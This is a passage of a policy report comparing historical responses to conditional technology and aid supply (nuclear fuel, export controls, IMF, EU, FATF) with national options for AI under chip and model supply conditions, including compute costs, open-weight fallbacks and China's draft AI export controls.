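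Military governments ran both Brazil and Argentina when their enrichment programmes began, and each country watched the other's programme closely, so American terms were only one motive. Neither country built a bomb. In 1991, under elected governments, they agreed to inspect each other and accepted international safeguards on all their nuclear material, but both kept their enrichment technology. The results for energy were poor. Brazil finished only one of the eight planned German reactors, in 2000.

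### India's long experience of refusals

India resisted the longest. In 1963 the United States had promised to supply fuel for two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for thirty years. India accepted inspections there but refused to open its whole programme to them, arguing that a rule exempting the existing nuclear powers was discriminatory. After the 1978 Act, Washington allowed one last large shipment and then stopped. It enforced its own condition but kept the reactors running by arranging for France to take over the fuel supply in 1982.

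French supply shows why buyers can often avoid conditions of this kind by turning to another supplier. NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-136 from FCO 177-96* (2023) summarises a British official's letter about a conversation with a French counterpart, written before France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. France had decided in principle to require full-scope safeguards, but its existing contracts with India and Pakistan were making this difficult. The British official suggested that Britain and France announce the change together. The main suppliers agreed on a common rule only in 1992, fourteen years after the American Act.

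Meanwhile India built its own reactors from a Canadian design and learned to make their fuel and heavy water. This slowed its nuclear power programme considerably. The government had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000, although shortages of money and construction delays also contributed. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Ten years later, the United States and the other suppliers exempted it from full-scope safeguards in return for inspections at its civilian sites.

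Goswami sees the 2008 agreement with the United States as an example of a denial regime adapting to changed circumstances, and argues that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage. India did get better terms than the 1978 Act had offered, but it waited thirty years for them. Its growing economy and Washington's wish for a partner against China probably mattered at least as much as its reactors.

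India had similar experiences with supercomputers and rockets. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell it a powerful Cray supercomputer for research but sold it a smaller one for weather forecasting, with restrictions on its use. In 1988 India set up a national centre to build its own. The centre's first computer, PARAM 8000, was ready in 1991 and cost far less than a Cray. It linked many modest processors from Britain, so India no longer depended on the United States for the complete machine but still depended on a foreign supplier for the processors.

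Rockets took far longer. In 1991 India agreed to buy Russian engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected that the technology could be used in missiles and imposed sanctions. In 1993 Russia withdrew the technology but still sold India seven finished engines. India used these while it developed its own engine, which first flew successfully in January 2014. India succeeded despite being denied the technology, but it took more than 20 years, which is too long for a country that needs a technology within five.

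### The countries that accepted the terms

| Country | Response to American nuclear terms | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| India | Refused full-scope safeguards; built reactors and weapons | Exempted in 2008 |
| Brazil | Secret enrichment programme | Full-scope safeguards; kept enrichment |
| Argentina | Secret enrichment programme | Full-scope safeguards; kept enrichment |
| South Korea | Gave up a French reprocessing plant in 1976 | Builds and exports reactors; imports enriched fuel |
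| Taiwan | Closed weapons-related facilities in 1977 and 1988 | Ran reactors on imported fuel until 2025 |
| West Germany | Accepted inspections; enriched uranium with Britain and the Netherlands | Kept its share in the joint enrichment company |

South Korea had started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and planned to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. American officials threatened the financing of its next power reactor and, more seriously, the alliance that protected it from North Korea. Taiwan also depended on American protection, and it bought its reactors and most of its fuel from the United States. Both gave in, though Taiwan later tried again and had to give in a second time.

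South Korea kept building reactors. The terms had ruled out some activities, such as extracting plutonium, and it invested in those still allowed. It became one of the world's leading reactor makers and in 2009 won a contract for four reactors in the UAE. The UAE made a similar choice that year. It promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and got a clause allowing it to ask for new terms if a neighbour received better ones. It took much the same approach to AI chips in 2025.

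West Germany is harder to classify because it both complied and hedged. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors in, but it also set up an enrichment company, Urenco, with Britain and the Netherlands so that it would not have to buy all its fuel from the United States. When the 1978 Act required the United States to renegotiate its nuclear agreement with the European Community, the Europeans were in no hurry, and successive presidents extended the old agreement year by year until a new one took effect in 1996. The United States was more patient with this large group of allies, which had another source of fuel, than it was with India.

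Six countries chosen because they are well known cannot show how often states comply. The political scientist Nicholas Miller used a much wider sample in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), covering countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He also listed the occasions on which the United States had imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made such sanctions almost automatic. Miller tested whether countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection then became less likely to start a weapons programme.

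The threat of American sanctions discouraged governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but sanctions had a poor record of stopping programmes already under way. Miller argues that this is because governments with a lot to lose expected to be punished and never started. Only governments that were relatively insulated from American pressure went ahead, and they were the least likely to stop once sanctions came. Suppose, to take invented figures, that twenty governments consider a weapons programme and the threat of sanctions discourages sixteen. The other four start, suffer sanctions and carry on. Someone who looked only at those four would conclude that sanctions never work, even though the threat had deterred most of the governments.

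Most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same period, and interest in nuclear weapons may have been fading anyway. Miller's comparison between more and less dependent countries only partly accounts for these changes, because the dependent countries also had American protection and so had less need of a bomb.

The same selection bias affects the evidence on AI. An index of sovereign AI projects records the governments that built something but omits those that considered a national model and then accepted a supplier's terms instead. Lists of countries that defied technology controls, which always include India and China, similarly omit the countries that accepted them.

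Unlike chip conditions, American nuclear policy treated building a domestic enrichment or reprocessing plant as an offence in itself, so a country that built one risked losing much more than fuel. Chip conditions mostly concern customers, security and resale, and a recipient can train a national model without breaking any of them. The nuclear record shows that dependent states usually accept terms, but it probably understates how many would build a fallback if they were free to.

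### What Cold War controls did to relations among allies

The conditions described so far applied to what a country did with its own supplies. The United States also wanted its allies to limit what they sold to others, which is closer to the customer checks now attached to AI chips. From 1949 to 1994 it pursued this through CoCom, a committee in Paris where it agreed with Japan and most of its NATO allies on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was an informal agreement with no treaty, partly because some governments did not want to publicise what they were doing.

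Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, judge that these export controls worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list of controlled goods was short and Washington generally deferred to its partners. Members also traded little with the Soviet Union and all regarded it as a military threat. In the 1970s they began asking for exceptions, eventually thousands a year, and each exception encouraged others. Similarly, in the best-known violation, the Japanese company Toshiba turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. Toshiba's machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

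The worst quarrel was over a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted equipment for the pipeline and applied the restrictions to European companies that used American technology. European governments told their companies to ignore the order and honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, who was close to Reagan, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Reagan lifted the restrictions within a year.

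None of this led Europe to build a complete substitute for American technology. Its governments refused to enforce one rule, but they stayed in the alliance and kept attending the meetings in Paris. Lind and Mastanduno find more of a defensive response among companies, some of which began to replace American parts in their products so that American rules would no longer apply. They cite the satellite industry. The United States tightened its satellite export rules after CoCom ended, and American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

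Some of that fall probably had other causes, such as the collapse in demand for communications satellites after 2000 and the growing strength of European manufacturers. But a government can easily miss this kind of response, because an engineer can pick a different component without any national programme, budget or speech.

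## What does research on conditional aid and governance pressure show?

The technology cases above are few and mostly famous, whereas conditions on loans and aid are common. Kentikelenis and colleagues (2016) found 55,465 conditions in the loans that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made to 131 countries between 1985 and 2014. With so many cases, researchers can study governments that quietly accepted the terms as well as those that made headlines by refusing.

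People use the word "backlash" for three reactions to aid conditions. A government can refuse the condition and give up the money, find another donor, or build a substitute at home, for instance by raising taxes or saving enough foreign currency that it no longer needs to borrow. Only the third corresponds to a defensive response in AI. Many governments do none of these and instead sign the agreement but don't carry it out.

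### Loans from the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF lends to governments that cannot pay for imports or foreign debts. In October 2025, 86 countries owed it money, according to Nahida, writing for the charity Christian Aid. The IMF pays in instalments and can stop if the government misses a condition, such as cutting its deficit. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis studied 763 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2015. The IMF suspended 512 of these (about two thirds) over compliance problems and never resumed 291 (38% of all 763), according to Insider Zim's *Damning report on why IMF structural adjustment programmes fail*.

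Countries that defied the IMF seldom became independent of it. Borrowers averaged six programmes each over the 35 years, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. Reinsberg and his colleagues call this a "dependency trap", in which a government drops an unpopular reform, investors lose confidence, and soon only the IMF will lend to it. In 30 emerging economies, the permanent interruption of a programme raised the government's borrowing costs by about 3%, according to *The Complexity of the IMF's Programmes*. Some of that increase may have had other causes, since governments often abandon a programme when the economy is already getting worse.

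Critics blame the failures on a lack of "ownership", meaning that governments don't see the reforms as their own. Eurodad's *Flawed conditions* makes this argument about the World Bank, which also attaches conditions to its development loans. The IMF's own evaluators still had concerns about ownership in 2018, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Structural adjustment is dead long live structural adjustment* (2019).

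A simpler explanation, from Reinsberg and Stubbs in The Conversation's *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*, is that many programmes require too much and each additional condition makes an interruption more likely. Pakistan's current programme had 75 structural conditions and 30 standing commitments by May 2026, according to Dawn's *The lender that governs* (2026). However, the IMF may also set more conditions for governments it trusts less, in which case the number of conditions is partly a result of existing problems rather than their cause.

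The World Bank often paid borrowers that had broken its loan conditions. *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2015) summarises two studies that found this. Svensson (2003) examined around 200 World Bank adjustment programmes and found that payments did not depend on whether the borrower had carried out the reforms. Kilby (2009) found that breaking conditions reduced payments only for countries that were not political allies of the United States. A government that expects to receive the money anyway has little reason to refuse the terms, look for another lender or build its own alternative.

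### When donors can credibly threaten to stop

Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that Western threats to cut aid were not credible during the Cold War. An African government that lost Western money could turn to the Soviet Union, and the West would lose an ally. Dunning reanalysed data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 that had shown a small positive effect of Western aid on democracy, and found the effect only in the later years, as the Cold War was ending and afterwards. Mkandawire (2010) also observes that African governments could no longer play one donor off against another, but he considers this a loss because it left them less room to choose their own policies.

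This is a before-and-after comparison, and much else changed in Africa around 1990. In *Did aid promote democracy*, Jablonski and colleagues (2015) suggest that donors began to monitor aid more closely, especially technical assistance, which left rulers with less money to reward their supporters and forced them to concede political rights to their opponents. If they are right, the threat to withdraw aid mattered less than control over how recipients spent it.

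Some threats to cut aid still lacked credibility after the Cold War. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, finds that undemocratic governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to block political change. Kazakhstan may be in a similar position today because it has uranium and belongs to both the American and Chinese AI groups.

### What Chinese lending did to World Bank terms

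Hernandez tested whether a rival lender weakens conditions. He compared the number of conditions in World Bank loans to African countries from 1980 to 2013 with the aid each country had received from China and other donors the year before. He allowed for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected all the countries in a given year, and factors such as debt and income.

Countries that received more Chinese aid got World Bank loans with fewer conditions. The abstract of the study published in 2017 reports 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. The study's 2015 working paper gives a much more plausible estimate of 16% fewer conditions when Chinese aid rises by one log point, to about 2.7 times its previous level.

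The result is fragile. In the working paper, it disappears from one version of the analysis that omits the less important control variables, although it returns when Hernandez considers each new donor's aid at the same time. He also had to rely on media reports for the Chinese figures, and counting conditions gives a demand to publish a budget the same weight as a demand to privatise the railways. Other researchers have since found that Chinese aid has no effect on how strict World Bank conditions are. In *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, Maroof separated the legal conditions for payment from looser progress markers and concluded that China was challenging the way the Bank provides aid in Africa.

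Individual cases show more clearly that governments switch funders. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank demanded that it become more transparent and stop taking short-term loans secured on oil. Angola took a $2 billion oil-backed loan from China instead. After its 2011 revolution, Egypt turned down a $3 billion loan from the IMF and the World Bank and accepted a $1 billion grant from Qatar and Saudi Arabia with no conditions. Egypt was willing to take a third as much money to avoid the terms, though it would not have to repay the grant.

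The Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, scaled back a deal with China to keep its place in a large debt relief scheme run by Western donors, who were offering more than China. The $9.2 billion minerals-for-infrastructure deal, negotiated in 2008, would have disqualified the country from the scheme, so the government cut it to $3 billion.

### The EU's offer of membership

The most successful conditions in this research are those the European Union set for countries that wanted to join. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, explain that success with their external incentives model, in which a government complies if it values the reward more than what it must give up to meet the conditions. Larger and earlier rewards make compliance more likely. The government also needs to know exactly what the EU wants, and to believe that it will get the reward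 if it complies and won't if it doesn't.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier state the model in words, but a short formula captures most of it. Let R be the value of the reward, q the chance of getting it after complying, r the chance of getting it without complying, and C the cost of complying. The government complies if

*(q − r)R > C.*

Suppose R is 100. With q at 0.9 and r at 0.1, the government will accept costs of up to 80. If it doubts the promise and q falls to 0.3, it will accept only 20. If it trusts the promise but the threat is empty, with q at 0.9 and r at 0.8, it will accept only 10. The American allies in Kilby's study were in this last position. A rival donor also lowers the limit. If the rival offers 60 without conditions and the government can take only one offer, it will comply with the original terms (q = 0.9) only if they cost less than 30.

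*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) found that the credibility of the EU's membership offer best explained where the EU had succeeded. The Central and Eastern European candidates mostly believed they would get in, and they adopted EU rules. Turkey had good reason to doubt that it would be admitted. Between 55% and 59% of EU citizens opposed Turkish membership from 2005 to 2010, and France and Austria planned referendums on it. By 2017, about half of the subjects in Turkey's negotiations were frozen. Greece had been blocking talks with Macedonia since 2009 because of a dispute over the country's name. In both Turkey and Macedonia, democracy improved at first and then got worse once membership looked remote. However, these are only two countries, and domestic politics could explain much of the decline, particularly in Turkey.

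From 2008 to 2015, most of the new members received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than the older members did, though Poland was the main exception. This was less expected, because the model predicts that compliance should fall once countries have joined and received the reward. One explanation is that candidates had set up offices to apply EU law before joining, and these kept working afterwards.

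Conditions on democracy lasted less well. Hungary and Poland weakened checks on their governments, and the EU could not impose its strongest sanction unless all the other members agreed. Hungary backed down on forcing judges into early retirement because this broke an ordinary EU law that the Commission could enforce in court. But the government complied with the ruling by compensating the judges instead of giving them their jobs back.

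No candidate country tried to build a substitute for EU membership, and it is hard to see how any of them could have. The EU accounted for almost 75% of the Western Balkans' trade in 2016, compared with 5.5% for China and 4.7% for Russia.

### A blacklist that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets global standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has only 39 members, and its standards are not legally binding. Since February 2010 it has published lists of countries that fall short. Most of these countries go on the "grey list", which carries no formal penalty.

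The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that the penalty for being on the FATF's list comes from banks. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she explained that regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, so many banks use the list to judge which countries are risky. Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive, and the country's own banks press their government to change the law. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad joined the lobbying.

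Morse found that listed countries were eight times as likely as others to adopt strong laws against terrorist financing. Almost all of them did so within five years of being listed, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. None of the countries later listed had such a law in 2009, so they overtook countries that had started ahead of them. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, took longer than many listed countries.

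Passing a law against a crime does not necessarily reduce it. Morse says that terrorist attacks tend to fall after a country passes a strong law against terrorist financing, but that the law may not be the cause, because governments worried about terrorism also take other measures. There are no good figures for money laundering.

Researchers also disagree about whether listing does financial harm. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that money flowing into a country falls by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP after grey-listing, and that only 40% to 70% of the loss comes back when the country leaves the list. They argue that earlier studies missed the effect because they used annual data. But other researchers, with a more complete record of the listings, found no link between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World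 Bank aid. They think governments comply because they believe the list will hurt them. If so, a supplier can get compliance with a threat that does the recipient very little financial harm.

Banks sometimes went much further than the FATF intended. Vanuatu and Nauru lost all their foreign banks for a time, and Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each. American exporters cut off lawful Chinese customers after 2007 for much the same reason that banks withdrew. Governments overreact too. Just Security describes what an African research group calls "grey list induced panic", in which governments respond with excessive regulation more often than with real reform.

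Not every list has this power. In 2019 the European Commission proposed its own list of 23 high-risk places, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories, but the EU's member governments unanimously rejected it.

### Laws against foreign-funded groups

Donors often give money to local charities and campaign groups instead of to the government, sometimes to strengthen democracy. *Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries passed laws limiting foreign funding for such groups between 1993 and 2012. These governments knew that the laws would damage their reputation and that they might lose aid, but they believed the groups were helping the opposition.

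OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?* summarises the researchers' statistics on laws restricting NGOs. Countries that passed these laws received an average of $750 million of aid a year. A country that received $2.1 billion was 6% more likely to pass one, or 11% more likely if it also held competitive national elections. Governments often passed them in the year after an election, when they had secured power and wanted to weaken their rivals. The risk was 12% to 15% lower in countries where about three times the average number of international groups had registered. In Kenya, a coalition of local and international groups helped block one of these laws.

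Ethiopia's 2009 law came closest to demanding a domestic substitute for foreign funding, because it required groups working on rights to raise 90% of their money inside the country. Heiss and Chaudhry explain why domestic donations rarely fill this gap. People prefer to give to health, education and poverty relief, and wealthy donors may fear retribution if they support groups that criticise the government. The Ethiopian government had little reason to mind if the money never appeared, so its law rejected foreign influence without trying to replace foreign money.

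Most AI conditions, such as a duty to guard a data centre, do not threaten a government's hold on power in this way. The Diffusion rule's ban on using chips for repression or unlawful surveillance was an exception. A government that relied on surveillance to stay in office might have resisted that ban much more than the rule's paperwork requirements.

### Uganda's law against homosexuality

In Uganda, donors put pressure on the government over a law that was popular at home. President Yoweri Museveni signed the law, which increased the penalties for homosexuality, in February 2014. Several European governments withheld or redirected aid, and the World Bank postponed a $90 million health loan. Uganda's Constitutional Court struck the law down that August, but on the ground that too few members of parliament had been present for the vote.

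Parliament passed a harsher law in 2023, with the death penalty for some acts. The World Bank stopped approving new loans to the government that August. Museveni replied that Uganda would develop with or without loans. The government kept the law and looked for money elsewhere, including from China. In 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the law.

The World Bank resumed lending to Uganda in June 2025 with the law still in force, after adding measures meant to keep people from being excluded from its projects. Uganda had outlasted the pressure, as France outlasted pressure over its nuclear force. It had refused the condition and turned to other lenders, but the pressure didn't lead it to develop a way to do without foreign loans.

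### The American aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and by March it had cancelled more than 80% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. This was a withdrawal, like the AI cut-off of June 2026.

Some governments quickly spent more of their own money when aid was cut. In February 2025 Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the health budget to help replace lost American funding. The United States had given Nigeria more than $600 million in health aid in 2023, so the increase covered at most a third of that amount. It was still a clear domestic response to a particular foreign decision, but it came within weeks, much faster than a country could build a national AI model, which takes years.

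When the United States resumed funding, it made greater self-reliance a condition. In December 2025 Kenya signed a five-year health agreement under which the United States would provide up to $1.6 billion and Kenya would raise its own health spending by $850 million. Kenya is therefore building up domestic funding to meet a foreign condition rather than to escape it. Within days a Kenyan court suspended the part of the agreement on sharing health data.

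### How often did governments build a substitute?

None of these studies measures how often governments build substitutes at home. In the evidence gathered here, governments rarely built a substitute to escape a condition.

| Pressure | Most common response | Substitute built at home |
|---|---|---|
| IMF loan conditions | Sign, miss some terms, borrow again | Currency reserves in Asia after 1997 |
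| World Bank loan conditions | Sign, with weak enforcement; a few switched lender | None in the cases described |
| EU membership conditions | Comply while membership looks likely | None |
| FATF lists | Pass the required laws | None |
| Foreign money for local groups | Mostly no new law; 39 of 153 countries restricted it | Demanded in Ethiopia, with little success |
| Pressure on Uganda over its 2023 law | Refuse and look for other lenders | None |
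| American aid cuts (a withdrawal) | Varied | Partial, as in Nigeria |

The clearest example of a country building a substitute for IMF loans came after the Asian financial crisis. In 1997 South Korea accepted an IMF programme whose terms many Koreans found humiliating. It repaid the IMF in 2001, nearly three years early, and increased its foreign currency reserves from about $20 billion at the end of 1997 to more than $260 billion ten years later. Other research has found that countries that faced unusually many binding conditions were less likely to return to the IMF.

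South Korea had other reasons to build up reserves. Reserves protect a country if investors suddenly pull out their money, whatever terms the IMF sets, and buying dollars helps exporters by keeping the country's currency weak. In the 2008 crisis, South Korea avoided the IMF but still supplemented its reserves with a $30 billion credit line from the US Federal Reserve.

Another substitute is Russia's alternative to SWIFT, the interbank messaging network. Russia began building it in 2014, after Western politicians called for Russian banks to be cut off from SWIFT. It was responding to the threat of losing access, and it expected more conflict.

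### Where chips differ from money

Egypt could switch easily from the IMF to Qatar because money from either is worth the same. A government that loses its supply of leading AI chips has few other suppliers, so conditions on chips should lead to less switching than conditions on aid. In this respect, chips are more like EU membership or access to the banking system, where one gatekeeper dominated and most countries complied.

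But countries can build at least part of an AI programme at home, which they could not do with a European market or a global banking network. Domestic AI programmes, unlike higher taxes and bigger reserves, also have an industry lobby behind them. The aid record may therefore understate how often countries will respond to AI safety conditions by building their own programmes.

Enforcement also differs. The IMF can check what a government has done before paying the next instalment. Chips work for years after delivery, and the supplier can then withhold only later deliveries and support. A recipient could promise to screen its customers, receive its chips and then stop checking, much as World Bank borrowers took the money and dropped the reforms. The developer of a closed model can end access at any time, so this kind of evasion is harder.

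Open-weight models are the part of AI most like foreign loans, because users can easily switch from one to another. A ministry that dislikes the terms on an American model can download Alibaba's Qwen, just as Angola took a Chinese loan when it disliked another lender's terms.

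## How far can a country's own programme replace foreign AI, and is it as safe?

A ministry that downloads Qwen has its own copy of the model but usually runs it on American chips. How much foreign AI a country can replace therefore depends on the layer, such as chips or models. In late 2026 a middle-sized state can afford to run and adapt models on its own computers, and it can train a modest model from scratch. It cannot make competitive chips or, on its own, train a model as good as the best American ones.

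### What a middle-sized state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for the main options.

| Option | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model to national languages or needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Staff to test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Computers to run models for government and critical services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions |
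| Training one leading model in 2026 | Hundreds of millions |
| Training one leading model in late 2027 | $1–3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

Most governments could afford to run a large model domestically, even though a whole civil service would need many sets of chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. One such set costs $2–3 million at the price per chip implied by the table ($30,000 to $50,000).

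Training a modest model is affordable too. According to CNAS, the developers of South Korea's A.X K1 used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. That is no more than 2.7 million chip-hours, or under $7 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The full cost was higher because this figure excludes staff, data and failed experiments. CNAS counted 21 models trained from scratch by June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. CNAS judges that all 21 lag far behind the best models.

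A country's own programme can match older foreign models but not new ones. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

Chips are the hardest layer of AI for a country to supply itself. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. A few smaller countries control one essential step, as the Netherlands does through the machine maker ASML. This control gives them bargaining power but not their own supply of AI chips.

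### National budgets and the cost of the frontier

About 90% of the computing power for developing and running the most advanced AI is in the United States and China. Gomes cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI of roughly three quarters for the United States and about 15% for China. These figures are based on where the computers are, so some of the remaining 10% belongs to American companies operating abroad.

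Government spending elsewhere is also concentrated. In the CNAS index, ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. That might pay for training one leading model in 2026, but not for the computing cluster to train it on. If training costs keep growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, a budget that covers one training run now will cover 29% to 50% of one next year.

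India's AI mission has a five-year budget of about $1.25 billion, roughly the cost of a single training run in late 2027. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to invest in domestic companies. Britain's public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training leading models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Money is less of a problem in the Gulf. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, enough for several of the largest data centres, but it needs American licences for the chips.

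Subsidies do little to change these costs. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that even doubling electricity prices would cost an American data centre less than a one-year delay would. Most of the capital goes on computer equipment, which costs much the same everywhere. A government that wants more computing power at home may therefore achieve more by speeding up permits and grid connections than by offering subsidies.

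Dependence on foreign partners may be easing slightly. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's authors, reports that the first edition, published in April 2026, covered 139 projects. The share of infrastructure and model projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in that edition to 37% in the August update, but some of these projects may not have named their suppliers yet.

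### Is partial control enough?

Woodward and Rogoyski think that most countries should not try to train leading models. They recommend combining government agreements that guarantee access, domestic computers to run models, stored copies of open-weight models, and facilities shared with other countries. They also recommend using at least two independent suppliers and regularly practising the switch to a fallback. A sudden withdrawal of access would then make a country's AI worse but would not stop it from working.

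Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the opposing argument in *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the June cut-off. He considers a worst case in which the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military lead and the United States is too unpredictable to share it reliably. In that case, he argues, a country needs leading AI of its own whatever the cost, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". He thinks no middle power could build this alone, and suggests that the EU, Canada and Australia start together.

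In an interview a few days later, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht said the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, rising by around $100 billion for every six months of delay. One year would cost a hundred times as much as India's entire five-year mission. He guessed that it would need 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, clusters of that size would cost $90–150 billion and draw 4 to 5 gigawatts, about as much power as the whole campus planned in Abu Dhabi.

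The project would also have to start by relying on the United States, the country it was meant to escape, because it would need American chips and, at least at first, American AI systems that write code. Leicht doubts that Washington would supply chips for a foreign equivalent of Fable 5 after restricting the original. He suggests that the allies could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips, but thinks the project will probably never happen. He would prefer allies to host data centres for American companies in return for the same access to models that American customers get.

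Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues, more optimistically, that mid-sized economies could build competitive models if they pooled the computing power they have, plan or could soon obtain. The EU alone plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, which is at most a sixth of Leicht's estimate of 3 million. One American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. But Leicht's number is a guess, and the Oxford plan also counts computers outside the EU.

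The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that people could use such a high bar to justify doing nothing. Doing nothing would be a mistake, because the cheaper options are useful in many situations short of the worst case. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first do not require the best model.

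In the decision model above, the two sides disagree about D, the value of domestic AI during a cut-off. If second-best AI can do most of what a country needs, D is high and a small programme can be worth funding. If a country needs the best AI, D is close to zero for anything a single middle-sized state can build. The June cut-off fits the first view better, since most users could carry on with other models, but it is little evidence about a future in which one model is far ahead of the rest.

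### Kimi K3 as a fallback

A foreign open-weight model is usually a better fallback than a national one. Even at hacking, where American models have a clear lead, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as the best of them in the simulated attack described earlier, which the British and American governments' AI institutes (UK AISI and CAISI) ran. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June, got about two thirds as far as Kimi K3 on average.

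Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber capability between open-weight models and the closed models ahead of them had shrunk during the year.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers gave the models a way in, so these results overstate what Kimi K3 could do against a well-defended company. But the institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A government that adopts the model as a fallback would have to add its own controls.

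Moonshot later published the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store such weights themselves and own enough computers to run them, because a website or cloud company can stop offering a model at any time. Either the American or the Chinese government could order it to stop. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Companies including Microsoft and Nvidia opposed these limits.

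### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any one of three tests:

- training with at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or use.

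No released Chinese model appeared to meet the first test, but four, including Kimi K3, met the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so more will meet the second test.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it but may not get future versions. Without updates, this fallback loses value as other models improve, much as a national model does.

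For now, China seems to want to monitor open releases more than to stop them. The commerce ministry promised "automatic licensing" for open-source development, which would allow exports once the developer had registered them. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, but that China has no established procedure for technology exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered their models for open release by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

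The rules were still a draft in late November, although the duty to register exports was already in force. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the rules' scope as unsettled. Meanwhile, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so nobody outside the company could download the full version. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons, but the decision still left countries that relied on Qwen worse off.

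The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft would also ban exports of AI that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. The proposal may therefore have made Chinese models safer, though it also made their supply less certain.

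### Which models have to meet safety rules?

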